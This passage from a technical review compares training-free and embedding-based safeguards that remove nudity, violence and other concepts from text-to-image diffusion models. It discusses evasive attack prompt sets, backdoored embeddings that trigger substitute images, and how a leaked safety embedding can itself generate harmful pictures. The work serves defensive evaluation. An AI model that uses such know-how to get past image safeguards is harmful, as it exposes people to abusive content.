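The violence results fit Shin and colleagues' explanation fairly well. On the most lightly tuned model, SLD's written list raised defence success from 18.7% to 58.0%, far more than the "marginal" improvement the paper describes. The gain shrank to about 15 points at β = 1,000 and 2 points at β = 500, and at β = 250 the list slightly lowered the success rate. The list's four terms, "bleeding", "suffering", "with a gun" and "horror", closely match the four parts of violence that DUO had been tuned to remove.

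The nudity results are less convincing. SLD's list added only four points even on the most lightly tuned model. But in Jain and colleagues' comparison, SLD's medium setting gave almost no protection against Ring-A-Bell prompts even without fine-tuning, so the list may already have been too weak for these prompts. Shin and colleagues' tables cover only tuned models, so they don't show how much of the failure tuning caused, or whether a learned embedding would help an untuned model just as much.

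DUO is also an odd choice for testing whether models learn to ignore words. Park and colleagues designed it to remove visual features regardless of the prompt, and they left the text encoder and the cross-attention layers unchanged. The listed words therefore keep their embeddings, and SAFREE, which works on the text encoder's output, calculates the same directions from them before and after DUO. If SAFREE does worse on the tuned model, the reason is probably that the embeddings that still produce nudity there lie outside those directions. A method such as ESD, which fine-tunes on the words themselves, would test more directly whether models learn to ignore words.

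DUO's strength settings don't carry over to every model either. *Enabling Preference-driven Unlearning in Few-step Distilled Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) used DUO to remove celebrities from a model that samples in a few steps. Recognition of Angelina Jolie fell from 79.7% to 70.3% at β = 500 and to 28.1% at β = 250. SAFREE reduced it to 1.6% without fine-tuning.

### The images behind the embedding

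Shin and colleagues did not vary the image set, so it is unknown whether 20 pictures of nudity would do as well as 77, or whether a different selection would change what the safeguard removes. Gal and colleagues preferred about five pictures because they wanted a vector that combines well with other words. A negative embedding doesn't need to do that, so their preference may not apply here.

The choice of training pictures probably matters, because the loss rewards an embedding for reproducing everything the pictures have in common, not only the excluded concept. If most of the 77 pictures showed young women in a painterly style, the embedding could represent some of that too, and negative guidance would push ordinary portraits away from those features. This could account for part of the fall in preservation. NudeNet both selected the training pictures for nudity and scored the results, so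 the embedding may be best at removing the kinds of nudity that NudeNet recognizes.

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) addressed this problem in *Detect-and-Guide* by adding harmless pictures to the training set. Their learned embedding locates nudity in the picture, and guidance then acts only on that region. They started from the words "nude person", but the attention map for those words spread into the background and highlighted a cat, perhaps because the model associates animals with being unclothed. They optimized the embedding on five unsafe and three safe pictures. Each unsafe picture had a mask that marked the exposed parts of the body but not the face or hair, and the safe pictures had empty masks. Some of the pictures included dogs and cats, which trained the embedding to distinguish them from nude people. Shin and colleagues' textual inversion used no such counterexamples.

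An operator who uses Shin and colleagues' method also has to create or store harmful images, and possessing some kinds of these images is a crime. The learned embedding also needs protection, because anyone who obtains it can use it to generate what the safeguard excludes. When the researchers used one as a prompt for the original Stable Diffusion 1.4, the model produced a harmful picture.

The same result suggests that an operator may not need a new embedding for every model. Shin and colleagues took the nudity embedding learned at β = 500 and used it on the other three versions. With SLD, it blocked 100% of the prompts at β = 250 and 98.9% at β = 1,000, the same rates as the models' own embeddings. At β = 2,000, it did slightly worse than the model's own embedding, blocking 90.5% instead of 93.7%, with a preservation of 0.691 instead of 0.712. With SAFREE, it blocked at least as many prompts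 as each model's own embedding. All four models were fine-tuned from the same original by the same method, so transfer to a model tuned in another way is untested.

A learned embedding can also steer towards safe content. *PromptGuard* (2025) trains safety tokens and adds them to the end of every user's prompt, where they work like a standing instruction. The operator doesn't have to maintain a negative prompt, but the tokens need training on examples of harmful and harmless requests.

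### A blacklist inside a published embedding

People share or sell textual inversion embeddings of particular people, characters and places on sites such as Civitai. An embedding for Stable Diffusion 1.5 takes up about 30 kilobytes, and anyone who downloads it can add it to any compatible copy of the model. If that copy has no safeguards, they can put a real person into a pornographic picture or a building into a faked disaster. The embedding's publisher cannot prevent this by changing the model, because users choose which copy to run.

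*Backdooring Textual Inversion for Concept Censorship* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) proposes building the safeguard into the embedding. The publisher draws up a blacklist of words and trains the embedding to produce an unrelated, harmless picture when a prompt combines it with one of them. In the paper's main example, the embedding S represents the Eiffel Tower. "A photo of S" produces the tower, but "a photo of S on fire" produces a red teapot. Security researchers call this kind of hidden response a backdoor, and attackers usually plant it to make a model misbehave.

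The training loss has one part for ordinary use and one for the listed words:

L(v) = E ‖ε − ε_θ(z_t, t, c(y, v))‖² + λ · Σᵢ E ‖ε − ε_θ(zᵢ_t, t, c(y + wᵢ, v))‖²

In the first part, z_t is a noisy latent of a picture of the subject and y is a neutral caption containing S. In the second, the caption also contains the listed word wᵢ, and zᵢ_t comes from the harmless picture that should appear instead. The constant λ balances the two parts. Training changes only the vector v, as in ordinary textual inversion.

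Calculating the full sum for a ten-word list makes training take about 5.5 times as long, so Wu and colleagues used random sampling instead. On average, half the training examples are ordinary ones with a picture of the subject, and the other half pair a randomly chosen word from the list with a picture of its harmless substitute. They trained for 10,000 steps on five pictures of the subject and two of each substitute.

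### How well the built-in blacklist works

Human judges decided whether each picture generated from a prompt with a blacklisted word matched that prompt. The protection rate is the share of pictures that did not match. In the 2023 study, it was 99% to 100% with the trained embedding and 2% to 23% with an ordinary one. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) developed the method further in *THEMIS*. They tested it on the original latent diffusion model of Rombach and colleagues and on Stable Diffusion 2.1, with 100 people judging the pictures.

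| Kind of misuse | Latent diffusion: ordinary embedding | Latent diffusion: with blacklist | Stable Diffusion 2.1: ordinary embedding | Stable Diffusion 2.1: with blacklist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deception | 3% | 99% | 25% | 98% |
| Sexual content | 8% | 100% | 47% | 97% |
| Illegal activity | 23% | 100% | 33% | 95% |
| Shocking content | 2% | 100% | 14% | 100% |

The 2023 paper attributes its results to Stable Diffusion 1.4, but many of its numbers are identical to those in the latent diffusion columns here. It also gives the word vector's length as 1,280, which is too long for Stable Diffusion 1. So the two papers are probably not independent confirmations.

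The protection rate is lenient because it counts a picture as protected whenever the picture fails to match the prompt, even if it shows neither the subject nor the intended substitute. That is enough for the publisher, who only needs the misuse to fail. Ordinary use was little affected on Stable Diffusion 2.1. The CLIP similarity between generated pictures and the subject fell from 0.85 to 0.80 for the embedding with a sexual blacklist and changed by less than 0.03 for the others.

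The protection also extends to some words that are not on the blacklist. An embedding trained with "on fire" on its blacklist had a protection rate of 99.5% for "fire" alone. Synonyms trigger this protection more reliably when they are close to the listed word in the text encoder's space, so Wu and colleagues advise publishers to list as many synonyms as possible. They group the synonyms and assign one harmless picture to each group. In a test with three groups, the protection rates were 96% for burning, 94% for rebellion and 100% for catastrophe.

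Protection was 89% to 95% against evasive prompts that used altered forms of blacklisted words. Other attacks produced the forbidden content, but the pictures no longer showed the publisher's subject. Protection remained at 96% after the researchers fine-tuned the image model on unsafe pictures.

### The choice of substitute and the length of the list

The harmless picture serves as a substitute concept, and the 2023 study found that the choice of picture matters. A plain logo or sign worked as well as an everyday object, with a protection rate of 100%. When Wu and colleagues used pictures of the subject itself as the substitute, so that "S on fire" should give an undamaged tower, protection fell to 67%, and the generated pictures followed the rest of the prompt less well. The researchers suggest that this training teaches the embedding to produce the subject whatever the other words are.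 The method does not reliably produce a normal picture of the tower, which a publisher might well prefer to a teapot.

A single embedding vector has limited capacity. When Wu and colleagues trained one embedding with three substitutes, some of the pictures blended, and an alarm clock and an elephant statue came out shaped like the red teapot. Blending is harmless in a picture meant only to block misuse, but longer blacklists also worsened the pictures from ordinary prompts. Using two or three vectors for the invented word increased the capacity. When the captions used to train the backdoor varied too much, arbitrary words began to trigger the substitute. The researchers acknowledge that the method sometimes blocks harmless requests, but they focused on misuse it failed to block because they considered that the greater threat.

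A site such as Civitai cannot add a blacklist to an embedding that someone has already uploaded, because the method trains the embedding from the beginning and needs the original pictures. The protection also works only if buyers lack the pictures or the knowledge to make their own embedding. Gal and colleagues needed only three to five pictures, so a buyer with a few photographs of a public figure can train an embedding with no blacklist. Most image models can generate the Eiffel Tower without an embedding. The method is more useful to the publisher of an original character or design whose pictures are not available elsewhere.

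## Prototype-guided erasure: several learned embeddings for one broad concept

One learned embedding can work well for an excluded concept that always looks much the same, such as Pikachu, which has a yellow body and pointed ears in nearly every picture. Violence has no common look, since it covers bloodshed, gunfights and riots, and a picture of a riot may contain no blood or guns. Cai and colleagues call concepts like Pikachu narrow and concepts like violence broad. In their examples, SAFREE and a weight-editing method called TRCE removed mainly the bloodshed and left the gunfights and riots.

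One direction may not be enough to erase a broad concept. Suppose that bloodshed, gunfights and riots correspond to the perpendicular vectors (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). Their average has a cosine similarity of only 0.58 with each. Projecting the average direction out of the bloodshed vector leaves (0.67, −0.33, −0.33), so two thirds of the original bloodshed component remains. With a separate vector for each form, a safeguard could remove whichever one matches the prompt.

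### ProtoRe: one prototype per concept

An earlier method, ProtoRe, used a single vector of this kind. Dong, Guo and colleagues introduced it in *Towards Test-Time Refusals via Concept Negation* (2023). ProtoRe starts with prompts from social media that express the excluded concept. CLIP's text encoder turns the prompts into vectors, and a clustering algorithm finds their centre, called the prototype.

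ProtoRe then acts inside the cross-attention layers. The latent's queries Q stay the same, but the prototype supplies a second set of keys K̂ and values V̂:

Â = softmax(QK̂ᵀ / √d) · V̂

A_new = A − σ · Â

Here A is the layer's normal output for the user's prompt, Â is the part of the picture that responds to the prototype, and σ sets the strength of the subtraction. To exclude several concepts, ProtoRe subtracts one such term for each.

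Dong and colleagues first excluded ten everyday objects, one at a time. ProtoRe reduced an image classifier's average recognition of the excluded object from 83.8% to 9.5%, compared with 12.6% for ESD and 53.0% for SLD. Recognition of the other nine objects was 74.3% with ProtoRe and 63.2% with ESD. Almost all the remaining failures involved churches, which the classifier still recognized in 85.2% of pictures. The team found that ProtoRe struggles with things that fill the whole frame. In this test, the prototype was the embedding of the object's name, so the results support the subtraction in the attention layers but do not test the clustering.

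On I2P, the share of inappropriate pictures fell from 39% to 9%. Dong and colleagues say their base model is Stable Diffusion 2.1, but their figures for the unprotected model and SLD are identical to those Schramowski and colleagues published for version 1.4. Some of the improvement may therefore come from the newer model's filtered training data.

Dong and colleagues acknowledged that a single prototype suits some concepts poorly. Descriptions of violence, for example, may concern physical force, possible harm or psychological effects, and this variety makes it hard to find one suitable centre by clustering.

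### From paired prompts to 16 prototypes

Cai and colleagues' method, presented at CVPR 2026, keeps several centres per concept and derives them from pictures. It begins with 400 prompts for a broad concept, or 100 for a style or character. Each prompt has a counterpart that omits the concept but keeps everything else. In one pair, "artistic nude silhouette" becomes "casual clothing", while the dressing room, lighting and camera angle stay the same.

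The image model draws four pictures from each version. It uses the same seeds for both, a seed being the number that fixes the random starting noise, so that the two sets differ mainly in the concept. A broad concept therefore requires 3,200 pictures. CLIP's image encoder turns each picture into a vector, and the method subtracts every counterpart's vector from every vector that includes the concept:

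d_ijk = z_ij − z⁻_ik

Here i is the number of the prompt pair, and j and k each run over its four pictures. This gives 16 differences per pair and 6,400 in total. Only four of the 16 compare pictures with the same seed, so the other 12 also reflect chance differences in composition. If all 16 fall in the same cluster, the 12 extra comparisons do not change the average. If they fall in different clusters, composition could influence the prototypes.

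The clustering algorithm, k-means, places K centres among the differences, assigns each difference to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its group, and repeats the last two steps. The final centres p₁ to p_K are the image prototypes. Cai and colleagues used 16 prototypes for each broad concept, two for each character and one for each style.

Stable Diffusion takes its instructions as text embeddings, so the method next learns a soft prompt q_k for each image prototype. A soft prompt is a short series of vectors that enters the text encoder in place of words. It starts as random numbers, and 2,000 optimization steps raise

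cos(p_k, E(q_k))

where E(q_k) is the text encoder's vector at the end marker, projected into the space that CLIP's texts and images share. Unlike textual inversion, this search never runs the image network. It therefore does not check whether the model would draw the excluded concept from q_k, and it sets a target for only one of the 77 vectors that the image network receives.

Results from *TRCE* (Chen, Guo and colleagues, 2025) suggest that the end marker is at least a good place to look. The first stage of the method edits the cross-attention matrices so that the end-marker vector of an unsafe prompt has the same effect as that of a similar safe prompt. This reduced the share of sexual I2P prompts that produced nudity from 34.7% to 5.1%. Editing the response to the keywords' own vectors instead reduced it to 22.8%.

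### Following a prompt through the method

When a user enters a prompt c, the method finds the most similar prototype:

k* = argmax_k cos(E(c), E(q_k))

If this similarity is below a threshold τ, the sampler uses ordinary guidance. Otherwise it adds a negative term:

ε̂ = ε(∅) + s · [ε(c) − ε(∅)] − β · [ε(q_k*) − ε(∅)]

The constant β sets the strength of the push away from the prototype.

For example, the prompt "protesters overturn a burning car in a city square" might have a similarity of 0.21 to a bloodshed prototype, 0.24 to a gunfight prototype and 0.38 to a riot prototype. With τ = 0.30, the method selects the riot prototype. For one number in the latent, the network might predict 0.40 with the empty prompt, 0.50 with the user's prompt and 0.52 with the riot prototype. At s = 7.5, ordinary guidance would give 1.15. With β = 5, the result is 1.15 − 5 × (0.52 − 0.40) = 0.55. If "shoppers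 cross a city square" has a similarity of at most 0.15 to any prototype, the safeguard doesn't change its picture.

When β equals s, the formula becomes TraSCE's rule, which falls back to the empty prompt when the predictions for the user's prompt and the excluded concept coincide. If β is smaller than s, some of the push towards the excluded concept remains even when the two predictions coincide.

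Applying one prototype at a time keeps unrelated corrections from interfering with each other. *When Safety Collides* (2026) measured this kind of interference with broader categories. For sexual prompts, steering away from sexual content alone reduced the share of harmful pictures from 51.0% to 7.8%, while steering away from all categories at once reduced it only to 18.2%. For violent prompts, the choice hardly mattered (22.8% compared with 24.0%).

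The drawback is that a prompt with two unwanted concepts, such as a riot with nude protesters, triggers only one correction. Cai and colleagues show an image with both Snoopy and Van Gogh's style removed, but their published algorithm has no rule for applying two prototypes together.

### Results on I2P and evasive prompts

For the I2P test, Cai and colleagues put the prototypes for all seven categories into one bank. The table shows the share of pictures generated with Stable Diffusion 1.4 that Q16 flagged.

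| Category | No safeguard | SLD | SAFREE | TRCE | Prototypes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate | 21.2% | 41.1% | 4.8% | 7.8% | 3.8% |
| Harassment | 19.7% | 20.1% | 9.8% | 6.2% | 6.1% |
| Illegal activity | 19.4% | 19.4% | 10.9% | 3.4% | 5.5% |
| Self-harm | 35.5% | 19.2% | 7.2% | 5.0% | 3.8% |
| Sexual content | 54.5% | 22.9% | 5.3% | 1.7% | 1.7% |
| Shocking images | 42.1% | 16.0% | 13.7% | 8.2% | 10.1% |
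| Violence | 40.1% | 19.7% | 9.6% | 6.2% | 5.8% |
| Overall | 35.6% | 35.6% | 8.8% | 5.7% | 5.2% |

The overall rate of 35.6% given for SLD must be wrong. Six of its seven category rates are below 23%, and the unweighted average of all seven is 22.6%. The unprotected model's overall rate is also 35.6%, which suggests a copying error. Cai and colleagues took the SLD row from the TRCE paper, where the same figure appears.

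Prototypes did better than SAFREE in every category, but they beat TRCE by only half a percentage point, or about 24 pictures if each of the 4,703 prompts produced one. Chen and colleagues, who developed TRCE, report a much lower rate for it, 2.0%, with the same base model, detector and unprotected rate. The ranking of the two methods therefore depends on which TRCE result one uses.

Shocking images remained the most common failure, at 10.1%. They were also common without a safeguard, so this is still a 76% reduction, smaller than for sexual content (97%) but slightly larger than for harassment (69%) and illegal activity (72%).

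TRCE was stronger against evasive prompts. The table gives their success rates, with FID for harmless pictures.

| Safeguard | Ring-A-Bell | P4D | UnlearnDiff | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.3% | 91.3% | 63.8% | – |
| SLD | 45.6% | 69.1% | 47.2% | 50.5 |
| SAFREE | 22.4% | 38.0% | 28.2% | 36.3 |
| TRCE | 6.7% | 2.0% | 7.7% | 48.7 |
| Prototypes | 6.7% | 14.5% | 13.3% | 45.1 |

Cai and colleagues' method blocked far more evasive prompts than SAFREE did, although they did not design it for that purpose. Its FID was worse. The FID scores for SLD and SAFREE match those in the original SAFREE paper, so they may come from a different set of images. For TRCE, Chen and colleagues report an FID of about 12, which shows that FID scores from different studies are hardly comparable.

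The method also worked on newer models. On Stable Diffusion 3.5, it lowered the attack success rate from 65% to 31% for Ring-A-Bell, from 72% to 9% for P4D and from 60% to 8% for UnlearnDiff. SAFREE's rates were 43%, 27% and 30%. On SDXL, the two methods tied at 24% on Ring-A-Bell, and the prototype method did better on the other two sets.

### The number of prototypes, the strength and the threshold

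To find a suitable number of prototypes, Cai and colleagues tested values from 1 to 128, doubling each time. They counted nudity detections in images generated from I2P's sexual prompts and Q16 flags in images generated from its shocking prompts. For both concepts, detections and the CLIP score fell as the number of prototypes rose to 16. With 32 or more prototypes, the CLIP score recovered much of the loss, while detections stayed fairly low.

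The researchers chose 16 as the best compromise, although by this description 32 looks at least as good. The CLIP score is also hard to interpret because the test prompts ask for the excluded concept. A recovery in the score could mean that more of the harmless content survives or that some of the excluded concept has returned.

The paper gives no values for the strength β or the threshold τ and does not test how they affect the results. *Obliviate* (2026), a study of a different safeguard, gives some idea of what to expect from β. It used negative guidance to fine-tune autoregressive image models, which generate a picture as a sequence of tokens. Stronger guidance generally removed more of the excluded concept but worsened FID, and the best strength differed between models.

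A push that is too strong can also produce pictures unrelated to the user's prompt. *Example-Based Spatial Guidance for Training-Free Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (2026) tested SLD on I2P and counted such pictures as failures. SLD's average success rate rose from 36.0% at the weak setting to 45.0% at the strong setting, then fell to 39.5% at the maximum. In one category, 86.7% of the pictures at the maximum setting were unrelated to the prompt.

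The threshold τ determines which requests the safeguard applies to. Lowering it would catch more indirect requests but also alter more harmless pictures. Like SAFREE, the method uses only the prompt's text, so it can miss prompts whose words seem harmless.

### Styles, characters and preparation time

To test narrow concepts, Cai and colleagues excluded the styles of Van Gogh, Monet and Picasso. They measured the LPIPS distance from the unprotected model's pictures, which should be large for the excluded styles and small for everything else.

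| Safeguard | Distance, excluded styles | Distance, other content | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.00 |
| SLD | 0.47 | 0.41 | 0.06 |
| SAFREE | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.04 |
| RECE | 0.48 | 0.33 | 0.15 |
| Prototypes | 0.44 | 0.18 | 0.26 |

By this measure, prototypes were the most selective method. They changed the excluded styles less than SAFREE did but left other content much closer to the original, probably because most other prompts fell below the threshold. Their FID was worse than RECE's, however, at 49.2 compared with 25.4.

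The evidence on characters is thinner. Cai and colleagues chose Mickey Mouse, SpongeBob and Snoopy, and report CLIP and aesthetic scores for styles and characters together. Their method had the highest aesthetic score in the comparison, at 5.58, but neither score measures how often a character was still recognizable. In one of their examples, excluding Snoopy did not spoil pictures of ordinary dogs.

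The paper lists a preparation time of 5.7 seconds, compared with 1,900 for TRCE and 4,500 for ESD. The 5.7 seconds cannot include generating the example pictures. At the paper's speed of one second per picture, the 3,200 pictures for a broad concept would take about 3,200 seconds, longer than TRCE's whole preparation. An operator needs to do this only once for each concept and model.

### What the prototypes contain

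Cai and colleagues examined each prototype by finding the closest words in CLIP's vocabulary. The 16 prototypes for sexual content include four for female nudity, three for lingerie and swimwear, four for artistic styles and two for men, such as shirtless wrestlers. One prototype seems to be noise, with "receptor" and "anesthesia" among its closest words. All the matches are weak, with cosine similarities of at most 0.23, so the labels are partly guesswork.

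Some prototypes describe things that are usually harmless. Five of the 16 prototypes for illegal activity concern graffiti and murals, and the researchers attribute this to web captions that associate graffiti with vandalism. Three prototypes for hate are close to words about American patriotism and the national soccer team. Prototypes for shocking images include beachwear and "blackhistorymonth", and one for harassment matches "smiles" and "joyful".

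A request for a mural or a poster for Black History Month could therefore trigger negative guidance, which would push the picture away from what the user asked for. Cai and colleagues did not measure how often such harmless prompts exceed the threshold. The stray prototypes may also help explain the results for shocking images, since only four of the 11 prototypes that the paper lists for this category concern gore or horror.

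### Forms missing from the starting prompts

Clustering can only find forms of a concept that appear in the example pictures. Cai and colleagues argue that nobody can list every form of a broad concept, but their method begins with a list. Their published code builds its prompts from "concept facets" in a settings file, which users have to edit for a new character or style. Dividing reference images into families by hand also requires someone to choose which forms to include.

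Suppose the prompts for violence covered bloodshed and riots but left out guns. A request for a gunfight might have a similarity of 0.24 to the nearest prototype. At a threshold of 0.30, the method would do nothing, and the user would get the gunfight. At a threshold of 0.20, it would steer away from blood or rioting and might leave the guns in place. A negative prompt with the single word "violence" would be less precise, but it would apply to every request.

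The image model's own biases can cause a similar gap. Gong, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Reliable and Efficient Concept Erasure of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, generated 60 pictures from the prompt "nudity" and counted 89 exposed female body parts and one male. Their method, RECE, derives its embeddings from that word. It cut female detections on I2P from 204 to 8, but male detections only from 56 to 10. Prompts that mention men could correct this imbalance. Cai and colleagues' prototypes include men, but their results don't separate male from female nudity.

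Adding more prompts does not necessarily help. *Beyond Text Prompts* (2026) tested 5 to 50 prompts for building its text representation of a concept, and the average similarity to the concept's own embedding levelled off above 30. By that standard 400 prompts are plenty, but a set of prompts can closely match the embedding of "violence" and still contain no gunfights, especially if the word mostly evokes blood. A direct test would remove one form of the concept from the starting prompts and measure how often the model still draws it. Cai and colleagues varied the number of prototypes but not the forms of the concept they started from.

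## The Safe Denoiser and exemplar packs: reference images as the guide

Cai and colleagues find their prototypes in pictures but translate them into text embeddings before steering. *Training-Free Safe Denoisers for Safe Use of Diffusion Models* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2025) introduced the Safe Denoiser, which uses pictures directly. It takes a set of images to avoid and calculates from them how to correct each sampling step. The set can hold nude pictures, copyrighted works or photographs of people who want the model to forget them, and the operator doesn't have to describe any of these in words. Kim, Kim and colleagues present the method as the first negative guidance based only on unwanted examples.

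### Taking the unsafe part out of a prediction

The derivation treats the network as a predictor of the finished latent, which follows from the predicted noise by the formula given for STG. Many training images could have led to the same noisy latent, and an ideal network predicts their average, weighted by how probable each one is. Suppose that every training image is either safe or unsafe, and that the current latent came from an unsafe one with probability p. The ordinary prediction D is then a mixture of S, the prediction based on safe images alone, and U, the prediction based on unsafe ones:

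D = (1 − p) · S + p · U

The sampler needs S. Subtracting p · U from both sides and dividing by 1 − p gives S = (D − p · U) / (1 − p), which is the same as

S = D + [p / (1 − p)] · (D − U)

The safe prediction is therefore the ordinary one plus a push away from the unsafe one. If p = 0.2, the weight of the push is 0.2 / 0.8 = 0.25. Suppose the ordinary prediction for one number in the latent is 0.2 and the unsafe prediction is 1. The safe prediction is then 0.2 + 0.25 × (0.2 − 1) = 0. Mixing the safe and unsafe predictions with weights 0.8 and 0.2 gives 0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.2, the ordinary prediction.

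The weight rises with p, from about 0.01 when p is 1% to 1 at 50% and 9 at 90%, so an ordinary request, for which p is low, gets almost no correction. *Signed Rectified Flow* (2026) derives a rule with a similar property for flow-matching models, in which the push grows with the ratio of unwanted to wanted images near the current state.

With an exact weight, the rule would also avoid guidance collapse, in which the push vanishes because the two predictions coincide. As p approaches 1, D approaches U, but the weight grows as fast as the gap between them shrinks, so the total correction, p · (S − U), stays large.

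### Estimating the unsafe prediction and its weight

A real sampler knows D, because the network supplies it, but has to estimate U and the weight. Yusuf, Jiang and Park (2026), in *The Safety-Aware Denoiser for Text Diffusion Models*, set out both approximations when they adapted the method to models that generate text by diffusion. The unsafe prediction becomes a weighted average of the N reference images x₁ to x_N:

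U ≈ Σ xₙ · q(z_t | xₙ) / Σ q(z_t | xₙ)

Here q(z_t | xₙ) is the probability density of reaching the current latent z_t by adding noise to reference image xₙ. Suppose two references have the values 0.9 and 0.3 at one position, and the first is three times as likely to have led to the current latent. Then U at that position is 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.3 = 0.75. This step uses neither the image network nor any text.

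The exact weight p / (1 − p) is out of reach, because it would require comparing the latent with every safe training image at every step. The sampler uses η · β instead, where

β = (1/N) · Σ q(z_t | xₙ)

and η is a constant that the operator sets by hand. The value of β still rises when the latent comes close to the reference images. But Yusuf, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *The Tokens Strike Back*, acknowledge that this approximation removes the theoretical guarantee from the text version, and the same reasoning applies to images. The approximate weight also has an upper limit at each noise level, so it cannot fully make up for a vanishing difference between D and U.

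These formulas make the content of the set important. If no reference resembles the picture in progress, every q is small and the sampler barely corrects the picture, even if it is plainly unsafe. β is the average of q over the whole set, so adding references for one form of a concept can lower β for the others. Suppose q is 0.5 for references that match the current picture and close to 0 for the rest. For a picture of a knife attack, a set of only knife attacks gives β = 0.5, but a set with 10 knife attacks and 90 pictures of blood gives about 0.05. U averages whole pictures, so it also includes the faces, furniture and lighting they have in common.

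Noise changes what the average represents. For image models, q is proportional to

exp(−‖z_t − √ᾱ_t · xₙ‖² / [2(1 − ᾱ_t)])

Halfway through the noise schedule, at ᾱ_t = 0.5, a reference whose squared distance is 10 less than another's gets about 22,000 times the weight. A difference of 10 is small for a latent of 16,384 numbers. So U blends many references only while the noise is strong, and then quickly becomes a copy of the nearest one. A single nearest image may be enough to keep the model from reproducing a particular copyrighted picture, but it represents violence in general poorly.

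Yusuf, Jiang and Park found that 500 to 1,000 reference texts gave nearly all the safety benefit in text models, but that number may not hold for images, which vary in different ways. They also note that the method assumes far more safe than unsafe training data, and they recommend retraining if the operator wants to exclude a large share of what the model has learned.

### When to stop: Safety-Guided Flow

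The Safe Denoiser's exact rule applies at every step, but in practice prolonged guidance degrades the image. *Safety-Guided Flow* (Kim, Kim and Park, 2026) addresses when to apply guidance. It unifies the Safe Denoiser's kind of guidance with control barrier functions, a technique from robot planning that keeps a moving system away from obstacles by imposing geometric limits on its path. The unified framework steers away from the unsafe set using Maximum Mean Discrepancy, a measure of how much two sets of samples differ.

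Kim, Kim and Park argue from the barrier analysis that sampling has a critical early window, and that guidance must be strong inside it and should decay to zero outside it. Early guidance also worked best in their image experiments. This is consistent with how a sampler settles the composition first, and it suits the estimate of U, which represents the whole set best while the latent is still noisy.

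Safety-Guided Flow normally acts during the first 20% of sampling, or about 10 steps out of 50. *Safe Few-Step Generation via Velocity Editing* (2026) points out that a fast model that samples in four steps has no step inside this window, so the safeguard does nothing. The paper therefore applies the guidance throughout sampling and retunes its strength.

### What an exemplar pack contains

In *Example-Based Spatial Guidance for Training-Free Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*, Kil, Nam and colleagues at the Korean university KAIST combine reference images with words. Their method, EBSG, takes its instructions from an exemplar pack, a folder of short phrases and pictures that an operator can edit. The pack divides an excluded concept into families that look different from one another, usually four. Each family has keywords, a few example images and safe counterparts, which serve as substitute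 concepts. The pack for violence includes these phrases:

| Family | Keywords to avoid | Substitutes |
|---|---|---|
| Blood and gore | "blood splatter", "bloody wound" | "clean scene", "peaceful setting" |
| Weapon attack | "knife attack", "weapon threat" | "handshake", "calm conversation" |
| Physical combat | "brutal fight", "punching victim" | "friendly chat", "peaceful gathering" |
| Dramatic distress | "severed limb", "mutilated corpse" | "healthy person", "calm portrait" |

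For each family, EBSG averages the text embeddings of the keywords, the text embeddings of the substitutes, and the CLIP vectors of the images. It keeps the families separate when steering, as Cai and colleagues do with their prototypes.

### When, where and how the pack acts

**When.** A separate list of general words decides whether to intervene at all. For violence it contains "violence", "bloody scene", "weapon" and "fight". At each step EBSG compares the direction of the user's prompt with the direction of this list:

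cos[ε(c) − ε(∅), ε(h) − ε(∅)] > τ

where ε(h) is the prediction for the list's average embedding. If the two directions were (0.3, 0.4) and (0.4, 0.3), the cosine would be 0.96, well above the threshold of 0.35 for violence. If the list's direction were (0.4, −0.3), the cosine would be 0 and ordinary sampling would continue. Once the cosine passes the threshold, the guidance stays on until the picture is finished.

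EBSG then locates each family in the picture with two cross-attention maps. One uses the keywords as keys, and the other uses the average vector of the example images. At each location, EBSG takes the higher of each family's two scores and assigns the location to the family with the highest result. For instance, if blood scores 0.7 with words and 0.2 with images, and weapons score 0.3 and 0.6, the location goes to blood. The image map is meant to catch scenes that a metaphorical prompt produces without any telltale word.

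**How.** At each location, EBSG pushes the prediction from the winning family's keywords towards its substitutes:

ε̂_safe = ε̂ + s · M · [ε(substitute) − ε(keywords)]

Here ε̂ is the result of ordinary guidance, s is the strength and M is the winning score at that location. Suppose ordinary guidance gives 1.15, M is 0.7, and the predictions are 0.42 for the substitutes and 0.46 for the keywords. At s = 20, the result is 1.15 + 20 × 0.7 × (0.42 − 0.46) = 0.59. The picture hardly changes where M is close to zero.

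The example images therefore play a much smaller role here than in the Safe Denoiser. They help choose the family and the region, but the direction of the push comes entirely from text embeddings.

EBSG recalculates the regions at every step, so the same area can receive different corrections at different steps. In a test prompt that combined nudity with blood, EBSG assigned 98.5% of the overlapping area to sexual families at step 10 of 50, but 72.1% to violent families at step 20. This is one example, and Kil and colleagues have not tested overlaps more widely.

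### Results for all three image-guided methods

Kil and colleagues compared EBSG with the Safe Denoiser and Safety-Guided Flow, each of which they added to SAFREE. They tested Stable Diffusion 1.4 on evasive prompts meant to produce nudity. A vision-language model labelled every picture, and the safety rate is the share labelled safe or only partly unsafe, excluding pictures without relevant content. FID compares pictures generated from harmless captions with the unprotected model's output.

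| Safeguard | UnlearnDiff | Ring-A-Bell | MMA-Diffusion | P4D | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64.1% | 45.6% | 35.9% | 25.2% | – |
| SLD, maximum | 87.3% | 57.0% | 49.0% | 67.5% | 18.46 |
| SAFREE | 87.3% | 83.5% | 75.4% | 70.9% | 8.96 |
| SAFREE + Safe Denoiser | 90.1% | 81.0% | 73.5% | 70.9% | 7.44 |
| SAFREE + Safety-Guided Flow | 92.3% | 84.8% | 77.6% | 70.2% | 7.83 |
| EBSG | 97.2% | 96.2% | 84.2% | 97.4% | 6.31 |

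EBSG leads on every set, and it kept its lead when Kil and colleagues repeated three of the tests three times. But the ranking depends on the detector. On the same pictures, NudeNet flagged 9% to 43% of EBSG's and only 1% to 13% of those from SAFREE with Safety-Guided Flow. This may be partly because partial nudity counts as safe in the safety rate.

Kil and colleagues tested guidance from whole images on I2P. They used 60 prompts from each of the seven categories, chosen for high Q16 scores, and excluded one category at a time. The table gives averages over the categories and the time per image on an RTX 3090 graphics card.

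| Safeguard | Safety rate | Clear violations | No relevant content | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.0% | 63.1% | 1.9% | 2.6 s |
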